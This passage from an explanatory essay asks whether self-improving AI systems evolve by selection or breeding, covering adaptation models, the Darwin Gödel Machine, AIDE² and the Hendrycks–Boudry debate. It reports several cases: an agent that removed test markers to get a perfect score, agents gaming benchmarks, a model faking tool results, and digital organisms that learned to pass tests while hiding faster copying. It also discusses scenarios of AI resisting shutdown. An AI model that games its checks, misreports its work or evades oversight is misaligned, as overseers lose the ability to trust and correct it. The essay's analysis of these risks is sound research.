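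Near the best behaviour, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

Then the climate changes permanently, and a different behaviour becomes best. A small part of the population already behaves this way, while everyone else has the old behaviour. The outcome depends on the kind of evolution.

- **Darwinian evolution.** Neither type changes. The population adapts only because the better type leaves more descendants.
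- **Lamarckian evolution.** The worse type also learns. In each generation, it closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap and passes the improvement on.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the worse type generates *n* variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from zero up to a maximum ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best one. A small ρ represents a hard problem, on which even a lucky attempt makes little progress.

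Natural selection between the two types continues in all three cases. The adaptation rate measures how fast the whole population's regret shrinks in the long run. At a rate of 1, regret typically falls to 1/*e* (about 37%) of its previous value each generation.

The Darwinian rate is 2Δ, where Δ is the better type's growth advantage and equals the worse type's initial regret. The Lamarckian rate is −2 log(1 − λ), which depends only on learning. Agent-directed evolution adds 2*G* to the Lamarckian rate, where *G* measures the average contribution of the best variant. On the easiest problems (ρ = 1), *G* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

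### One case worked through

Suppose the best behaviour moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Then Δ = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193, so the better type grows about 21% faster per generation. Suppose also that learning closes 30% of the gap in each generation and that the agent tries four variants on the easiest kind of problem.

| Kind of evolution | Adaptation rate | Value | Share of regret left after each generation, in the long run |
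|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.39 | 68% |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 49% |
| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 4.88 | 0.8% |

After one generation, learning alone moves the worse type from 0.5 to 0.59. For the agent, the best of four variants closes 80% of the gap on average, which takes it to 0.74, and learning then raises it to about 0.76. After a second generation, learning alone reaches about 0.65 and the agent reaches about 0.79.

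These rates leave out a delay, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty, that can matter more than any of them. If only one individual in a million starts with the better behaviour, selection needs about log(1,000,000)/Δ, or 72 generations, before the better type makes up half the population. For most of that time, the average behaviour hardly changes. The delay has no upper limit, because the better type can start out arbitrarily rare. If no individual has the better behaviour, Darwinian evolution in this model never produces it.

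Learning removes the delay because the majority improves itself rather than being replaced by a minority. In this example, the learners cut regret to 1% of its starting level in 7 generations, even if none of them began with the right behaviour. Selection alone takes about 85 generations when the better type starts at one in a million.

In the long run, however, learning beats selection only if λ is greater than 1 − *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>, or about 18% here. If learning closed just 10% of the gap in each generation, the Lamarckian rate would be 0.21, well below the Darwinian 0.39, because learning makes the two types more alike and so leaves selection less and less difference to act on. Even so, the slow learners would cut regret to 1% in about 24 generations, compared with 85 for selection. Selection would overtake them only after regret had fallen to a few quadrillionths of its starting level.

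In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 starts with it. Learning closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour, and a variant can close at most half. Cutting regret to 1% takes an average of 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 for an agent that tries one variant per generation. Trying ten variants per generation reduces the agent's average only to 3.9, because the limit on each variant still applies.

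Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation per generation, but the gain may not justify the resources they use. If each variant uses 5% of the resources of a round of learning, and learning closes 10% of the gap, an agent that minimises its total resource use tries nine variants when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.2. It tries fewer variants on harder problems because each attempt gains less. If the agent has to test its variants one after another, each generation also takes longer, so faster adaptation per generation may not mean faster progress per day.

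### Assumptions that favour the agent

The agent's huge lead depends partly on the generous assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction, with only the distance uncertain, that an outside evaluator always identifies the best variant, and that learning also moves towards the right answer. A real AI would sometimes propose changes to its own code that made it worse, and a noisy test would sometimes rank the wrong version first.

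The assumption about direction, that variants always help, matters a great deal. If the evaluator in the worked example were useless and picked one of the four variants at random, the agent would do as well as if it had tried a single variant. Its rate would be 0.71 + 2 = 2.71, still almost four times the Lamarckian rate. Almost half of the gain from search therefore comes from having variants that always help, even without comparing them. The 4.88 is not an estimate of how much faster AI will evolve than bacteria.

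The model's version of Darwinian evolution is also weaker than evolution in nature. It has only two types and no mutation, so selection can spread an existing improvement, but no new ones can arise. The model may also understate the agent's advantage, because it holds the agent's learning ability, the reach of its variants and its evaluator fixed. This means a better agent can't become better at improving itself, though Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such feedback could speed up adaptation further.

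### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then drop the assumption that the evaluator is right. Suppose the best behaviour is still 0.8, but the evaluator picks whichever variant is closest to 0.7, and learning also moves towards 0.7. Measured against 0.7, the agent improves exactly as fast as before, at a rate of 4.88. With ten variants instead of four, the rate rises to 6.57. The test scores look excellent, but the agent settles at 0.7 instead of 0.8.

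The agent's regret, measured by the true standard, levels off at about 0.026, or 13% of its starting value. A slightly wrong evaluator can therefore still leave the agent much better off. An evaluator whose target was 0.3 would leave it with almost three times its original regret, and extra search would only get it there sooner. A real example of a misleading score comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

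Selection can still correct the population, because it depends on how many descendants each type leaves, not on the evaluator's score. As long as some individuals have the behaviour 0.8, they outgrow those at 0.7. But the correction proceeds at twice the remaining regret, a rate of only about 0.05. If the better type starts at one in a million, it needs roughly 540 generations to reach half of the population. Smaller errors do less harm in each generation but last longer. If the evaluator's target is 0.75, the better type needs about 2,000 generations.

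The correction also requires that the right behaviour still exists somewhere in the population. In the model, a type can become extremely rare without disappearing, but if a company replaced every copy of its software with a new version that lacked the behaviour, selection could not restore it.

A further condition is that the behaviour the developers intended must also be the one that leaves the most descendants. This is easy to miss because the model uses 0.8 for both. If the two differ, selection moves the population towards the behaviour that leaves the most descendants. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly rewards an AI tutor for giving away answers, and students also prefer tutors that do so. Those tutors then get the best scores and the most copies, so selection reinforces the evaluator's mistake.

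## How existing self-improving programs choose their changes

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that would prove a change to itself would help before making it. Such a program could improve without rivals, descendants or failed versions to discard. The self-improving programs that people have used since then test their changes instead, and many of them keep several versions and make new ones from the better ones.

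### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements taken as given) about the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function, which is a formula for how well things go over the rest of the machine's life.

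The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof about it. If it finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. The machine can change any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

To meet this condition, a proof must show that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and continuing to search, which includes waiting for any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, unlike a population, which can get stuck on a low fitness peak.

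A Gödel machine is a single machine with one lifetime, so selection has no population to act on. If anyone could build a useful one, it would improve without selection.

### Why the proofs are unavailable

Some useful changes can't be proved useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, and some of those statements could be about the benefits of a rewrite. The machine has to ignore such rewrites. Schmidhuber doesn't think this matters much, since a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events, and many improvements may be easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the time it takes to install the faster version.

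Time is a bigger obstacle. The initial proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of the running time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. In a language with 50 instructions, a program of ten instructions gets about one part in 10<sup>17</sup> of the time. If that program needs one second to produce the proof, the search could take about three billion years. Schmidhuber calls this searcher optimal in a technical sense that ignores constant factors, however large. The machine could replace it with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof using the original searcher.

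The axioms are even harder to supply. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run code. An extra tool for running tests may not help the agent, even though it seems like an obvious improvement, because a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms from which one could derive how a model with billions of learned weights will respond to it.

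Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much either where no proof exists. But people often adopt unproven changes by trying them and measuring the result. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" worked this way, with a program that modified itself as it learned and periodically undid any modifications that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. This also needs no population, because a single program can try a change and reverse it. The disadvantage is that the program has to run with each change while testing it.

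### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test and the single machine with a growing collection of coding agents. All of them use the same language models, whose weights stay fixed. What changes is the code around the model, which determines its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps:

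1. **Archive.** The system stores every working agent produced so far, including mediocre ones.
2. **Choice of parent.** It picks an agent at random, with better odds for agents that score well and worse odds for agents that already have many working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be picked as a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely.
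3. **Self-edit.** A separate language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. **Retention.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent.

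Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace a single passage instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never used their skills on their successors. Another had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

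| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system improved by 30 percentage points. The version in which agents didn't modify themselves improved by 19, and the version without the archive by only three. In this experiment, then, choosing among many stored variants mattered more than having the improved agents do the editing. The gaps are rough estimates, since Zhang and colleagues give a single score for each reduced version. They ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7%.

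The archive helped because useful changes sometimes looked bad at first. In the line of agents that led to the SWE-bench winner, the agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but the line later recovered. A system that kept only its best-scoring agent would have discarded both. The archive lets the system get past the kind of temporary loss that stops a bacterium from acquiring a useful pair of mutations when the first one alone does harm.

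Even directed changes often failed. Only 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of two other versions, one without the archive and one without self-modification.

The improvements also partly carried over to other language models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, beating the starting agent by little more than one percentage point when run with two models that weren't used during its evolution.

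### When the score is wrong

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

The 20% and 50% scores are therefore unreliable as measures of programming skill. The rise between them is stronger evidence of improvement, because the starting and final agents used the same model and so had memorized the same problems, though a better agent might have been better at recalling them. Scores also rose on Polyglot, which the researchers chose partly because models were less likely to have trained on it.

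The marker-removing agent mentioned earlier came from a separate experiment. With long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, including passing tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of eliminating this fault. Their scoring program inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and it counted a marker in the model's own text as evidence of a faked tool call.

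After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and had reduced the problem without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The scoring program found no fakes, but the model could still produce them. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was not hidden.

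The cheating agent had the highest score, so a system that favours high scores gives it more chances to become a parent, even if it has no wish to deceive.

### AlphaEvolve and AIDE²

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a similar method to improve programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that work correctly go back into the database. The system also keeps the programs varied, for example by letting separate groups evolve in parallel, so that one early success doesn't displace the others.

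*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that engineers have applied AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the matrix calculations that neural networks rely on. Some of that work could make AI cheaper to run, but AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite itself in the process, so this isn't self-modification as defined earlier.

A person writes the problem statement, the first program and usually the evaluator, which can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system did with their first request.

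*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which applies the idea to an AI research agent. In its inner loop, the research agent works on tasks such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm, with a fixed budget for each. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade.

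Two features of the grading make cheating harder. The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop grades it on data the agent never sees. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from winning simply by spending more.

In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites, including one on weather forecasting. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

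AIDE² keeps only the best-scoring version of its agent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps earlier versions too. This makes AIDE² vulnerable to luck, because if a poor rewrite scores well by chance, all later rewrites build on it. Accepted rewrites can also leave useless parts in the agent. The final agent had a rule for avoiding solutions whose high scores seemed due to luck, but when the researchers replayed the runs on the outside benchmarks, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

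The agents' tendency to cheat fell during the run, although the grade didn't measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked each agent to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains survived when they inserted the code into a real training program. The starting agent gamed its score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. The sample is small, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The final agent's prompts told it to prefer solutions that would hold up on hidden data, which may have reduced the cheating. The hidden grade also rewarded such solutions.

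### Do the improvements feed on themselves?

The term "recursive" suggests that each improved agent is better at making the next improvement. The main AIDE² run doesn't show this, because the engineers' version of the agent proposed every rewrite.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run propose rewrites, and compared it with the engineers' agent doing the same job, over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that the evolved agent was faster.

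The Darwin Gödel Machine offers somewhat better evidence of feedback. Progress slowed early when the original agent made all the edits, while the full system kept improving. By this comparison, self-modification accounted for about 11 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reviews simpler systems, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and reports that most gains stop within a few rounds. Without outside feedback, a model often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and revising can make its answers worse. The review also describes how models trained on their own output gradually lose variety, because each generation reproduces common patterns more faithfully than rare ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² avoid this problem by leaving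 the model's weights unchanged, but the fixed model then limits what better code around it can achieve.

This kind of ceiling may not apply to AI development as a whole, because companies also train new models, buy more computers and write harder tests. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers a stall in AI progress unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. That observation covers people and machines working together, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that closed loops level off.

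### What the programs are selected for

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets Lewontin's three conditions, but the selection is artificial because its designers chose to give more offspring to agents with high benchmark scores. An agent can't increase its number of descendants by copying itself, persuading a user or avoiding deletion. The system makes the copies and never deletes a working agent.

One requirement concerns reproduction, since the system discards any agent that can't edit code and so can't produce a successor. This resembles natural selection against sterility, though the designers imposed the rule. They also made each working offspring lower its parent's chance of being chosen again, so no single lineage can easily take over the archive.

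Newer systems let the AI control more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure that modifies them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², the rules for choosing among agents stayed fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task rather than only between generations.

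The Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents is closer to biology. It estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will perform, so an agent with a modest score can be valuable if its descendants do well. Unlike biological fitness, this measure depends on the descendants' benchmark scores rather than their number, so a line of three excellent agents could rank above a line of thirty poor ones.

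The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This could keep the test from becoming too easy or familiar. It also gives people less say over what counts as better, although they still design the process that changes the evaluators.

Existing programs use selection to improve themselves because no one can supply proofs that their changes will help. They don't need natural selection, and their scoring gives an agent no advantage for wanting to survive. A different evaluator could create that advantage. For example, if a company gave more computing power to whichever agent kept its customers longest, an agent that made itself hard to replace could score well.

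### Who chooses the next model

Commercial AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, though they don't yet choose them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code had become the bottleneck. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If review takes 10% of the total time, even instant coding can make the whole process at most ten times as fast.

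Writing code is still different from deciding what to investigate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. An independent rater might give a very different percentage, but a constant bias could not by itself explain so large a rise.

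Leading a project gives Claude influence over which changes get tried. Choosing a successor also involves deciding which model to train, whether to release it and how many computers to run it on. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which Anthropic thinks is the current path, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep control of the direction. The third is full recursive self-improvement. The shortage of human reviewers gives companies a reason to let AI systems do more of the reviewing. Those systems would then both propose changes and help decide which to keep.

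## Whether AI development resembles breeding or natural selection

For now, companies decide which AI models to release and how many copies to run, much as farmers decide which bulls to breed from. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will take this decision away from people and that selfish systems will spread as a result. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that breeding and evolution in the wild produce very different creatures. By 2026 the dispute had reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

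### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them, and he expects many competing systems rather than one all-powerful AI. New systems resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Systems that are useful, or merely appear useful, also tend to spread further than others.

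Competition then weakens people's control over which systems spread. In an invented example, a company has an AI write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, the managers just ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. In time the AI gets access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. No one decides to give up control, because each step only saves a little time or money. A rival that insists on a person checking every step pays more for slower work and loses business. Hendrycks expects the same pressure on countries that compete with each other.

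Under these conditions, less scrupulous systems do better. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of a competitor with the rule "never break the law", plus some profitable illegal ones. Hendrycks also expects an advantage for systems that convince their overseers never to switch them off, or that become part of something people can't easily turn off, such as a power grid. Some developers may build altruistic AI, but he expects less altruistic systems to outcompete it. People also lose influence over new AI systems once AI does the work of developing them.

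He calls this scenario speculative and far from certain, and allows that economic and global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe what a system does, whatever its motives. Selfish behaviour increases the spread of an individual's own information, such as its genes or code, often at the expense of others, while altruistic behaviour increases the spread of someone else's. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. This is selfish in Hendrycks's sense because the lion has more cubs of his own, whether or not he understands why.

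*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One example is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. By this definition, the assisting AI is selfish even if it does exactly what its users ask.

Hendrycks's definition of "selfish" is very broad. He says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job, and by that standard the power loom was selfish too. If "selfish" meant only "good at getting copied", selection would favour selfish AI by definition, and people would have no particular reason to worry. The worrying claim is that the traits that get an AI copied will also harm people, and whether that is true depends on what people and markets reward.

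In animals, selection can favour helping relatives, who share the helper's genes, or partners who reciprocate. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, Hendrycks thinks neither is likely to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking. People aren't related to such systems and might have little to offer in return.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that the argument lacks a model. To see why this matters, suppose that rule-breaking AI systems would multiply 10% faster each year than law-abiding ones without interference, but regulators shut down 5% of them each year. The rule-breakers' share then grows, because 1.10 × 0.95 is about 1.045. If regulators shut down 10%, the product is 0.99 and their share slowly shrinks. Hendrycks's argument is compatible with either shutdown rate. Harris's mathematical theory is one later attempt to supply a model.

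### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they consider those conditions a bare minimum that very different processes can meet. Their alternative comes from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space measures one feature that makes a population's evolution more or less typical of Darwin's theory. The dimensions include:

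- how accurately individuals copy themselves
- whether some parts of the individual specialise in reproduction, as eggs and sperm do in animals
- whether small changes in design usually make small differences to fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck.

Typical Darwinian populations have plenty of variation and copy themselves accurately but not perfectly. Other populations are marginal cases. Empires grow and shrink according to their strengths, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they lack new variation.

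Boudry and Friederich say AI development is unusual partly because designers can replace a whole system at once instead of making small changes. They add that developers borrow from rivals and from older systems, so AI lineages mix instead of staying separate. Biologists call borrowing within a generation horizontal transmission, and it is common in bacteria. Boudry and Friederich think it weakens natural selection, since a lineage gains less from a good idea that everyone else soon has. Hendrycks doesn't say whether changes to AI systems would come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate design.

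But borrowing can also make a trait spread faster, as it does with antibiotic resistance. If a trick for keeping users hooked proved profitable, companies could copy it from one another within weeks, and it would spread through the industry without any one company's systems replacing the rest.

Boudry and Friederich think the main difference is that intelligent designers direct the process, by proposing useful changes or by choosing which changes to keep. They consider the choosing more important. A dog breeder who relies entirely on random mutation can still end up with gentle dogs.

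They therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. In the broad sense, which includes breeding, selection acts on AI but doesn't reliably produce selfishness. In the narrow sense, which covers only blind selection, it often produces selfishness, but then Hendrycks has to show that AI development is blind. By their account, he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is reasonable when asking whether a population will evolve, but it is a serious gap when asking whether the population will become selfish.

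### The comparison with domesticated animals

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most choose their own mates. A population that escapes and breeds freely becomes feral.

Boudry and Friederich argue that present AI systems are domesticated. People decided which models to develop, approve and release; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models. Many dog breeds are gentle because people kill, or at least don't breed, dogs that attack humans. Developers will probably likewise weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

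A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich conclude only that a domesticated AI's traits depend on what its breeders want, which is a narrower claim than the word "domesticated" suggests.

Hendrycks's strongest reply is that competition may prevent breeders from getting what they want. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that led to costly legal settlements and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Regulation and liability laws also push companies toward safety.

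They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors for two reasons. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI can cause harm in too many ways to list in advance. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand the inner workings of large neural networks. But farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and their selection wasn't blind, even though it sometimes produced nasty surprises such as poisonous potato varieties.

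The aviation example also depends on failures being visible. Passengers hear about crashes and can choose another airline, but a customer whose AI adviser gives slightly slanted advice may never notice, and so never punish the company that made it.

A clever AI might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

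### Digital organisms that passed the test

Something similar happened in an experiment with much simpler programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of artificial evolution that surprised the researchers. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to see how small programs that copy themselves and mutate would evolve if no mutation could make them copy themselves faster.

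Whenever a mutant appeared, Ofria's software tested it alone in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population's copying rate levelled off for a while, then started rising again. The test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, and some mutants had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. They passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

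Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had about an even chance of passing the test, and it could still copy itself faster some of the time afterward. He finally stopped copying rates from rising by tracking them in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

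These programs had no motives to hide and did not know that anyone was testing them. The story therefore weakens the objection that the argument is circular, because selection can produce behaviour that fools a breeder even if no individual was selfish in the ordinary sense to begin with. It also meets the requirement for a gradual build-up over many generations.

But Ofria had less control over his programs' reproduction than a dog breeder has. He could veto any mutant, but the programs that passed copied themselves freely in an environment that rewarded speed, which made them partly feral by Boudry and Friederich's own criterion. Today's commercial models don't copy themselves between tests, but they would be in a similar position if a laboratory tested each version for safety and then chose which versions to build on by some other measure, such as the time users spent with them. As a remedy,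 Ofria's final solution suggests measuring the tested trait where the systems actually run.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario, which is nearly the same distinction Boudry and Friederich make. Programmers have used both kinds of evolution for decades. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contrasts evolutionary algorithms, in which a central program scores every individual and selects among them, with self-replicating programs, which have to survive and tend to leave more copies the longer they survive. It traces the self-replicating kind back to Darwin, a program created at Bell Labs in 1961.

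A later example is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human supervision. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of those parasites. The programs remained confined to the computers that ran the experiment.

| Population | Where changes come from | What decides which variants spread | What makes the copies |
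|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | Mutation and mating | Breeders | The dogs, in matings that breeders arrange |
| Commercial AI models | Mostly deliberate design | Companies and, indirectly, customers | Engineers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Rewrites by AI agents | Benchmarks that people chose | The surrounding software |
| Tierra | Random mutation | Survival and copying | The programs themselves |
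| Feral AI (hypothetical) | Copying errors or self-modification | Survival and copying | The AI systems themselves |

Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, because its agents also improve their own ability to write code. He replies that its selection is artificial because people set the benchmarks, and that none of its agents reproduce in the wild. But an agent that gets better at writing code might also get better at copying itself if it ever escaped, so an experiment can remain a breeder scenario while making an ecosystem scenario more feasible.

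### Can many breeders stay in control?

In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that he and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, so hobbyists, businesses and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming.

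Boudry answers that farming has usually worked this way. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without any plan, but the process still wasn't blind. He adds that different tastes pull a population in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way.

This works as long as the tastes differ. If a novelist, an accountant and a teenager all tend to keep using whichever assistant is hardest to give up, they select for the same trait without meaning to. Darwin called a similar process unconscious selection, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention it as a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

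In another passage from the original paper, which Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may select for obedience, but online platforms may then select for engagement, and attackers for the ability to do damage. Boudry says this is still breeding, by people with bad motives, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive.

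The distinction between breeding and natural selection matters for prevention, even though it makes no difference to the smoker. A government can fine a tobacco company or restrict what it sells, but if AI systems spread without anyone choosing them, there may be no company to regulate.

### Does a more capable AI become harder to breed?

The original paper's main objection to the comparison with livestock is that breeders select for traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, that don't affect their control over the animals. Müller and colleagues, according to the passage in Boudry, expect people to select AI for intelligence, which is the advantage that let people control animals.

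The objection is slightly wrong about domestication, because breeders also selected dogs for obedience, which directly affects control. But it is right that there is a real difference, since no farmer has tried to breed cows more intelligent than people.

Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger, and that these programs now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for survival or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He dismisses instrumental convergence, which would be a third source: an AI might seek survival because it helps with other goals. The chess example shows that greater skill need not bring disobedience, but it is much weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because even a very strong chess program can only choose chess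 moves and can't write to its owner or rent a server.

Thousands of generations may not take long either. If an AI agent produced a new version every ten minutes, it would go through 10,000 generations in about ten weeks. A million would take 19 years. The comparison with animal evolution is reassuring only if AI generations are slow or the number required is very large.

### The exchange over testing

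In the commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian process. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that even breeding can go wrong, because behavioural tests can miss rare failures. They added that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this is somewhat risky. But he points out that all breeders worked this way until genetic engineering and embryo selection. The precedent is less comforting than it sounds because a missed fault in an AI can affect far more cases. A breeder who misses a rare fault in a dog may get a few bad litters, whereas a model's faults are present in every copy.

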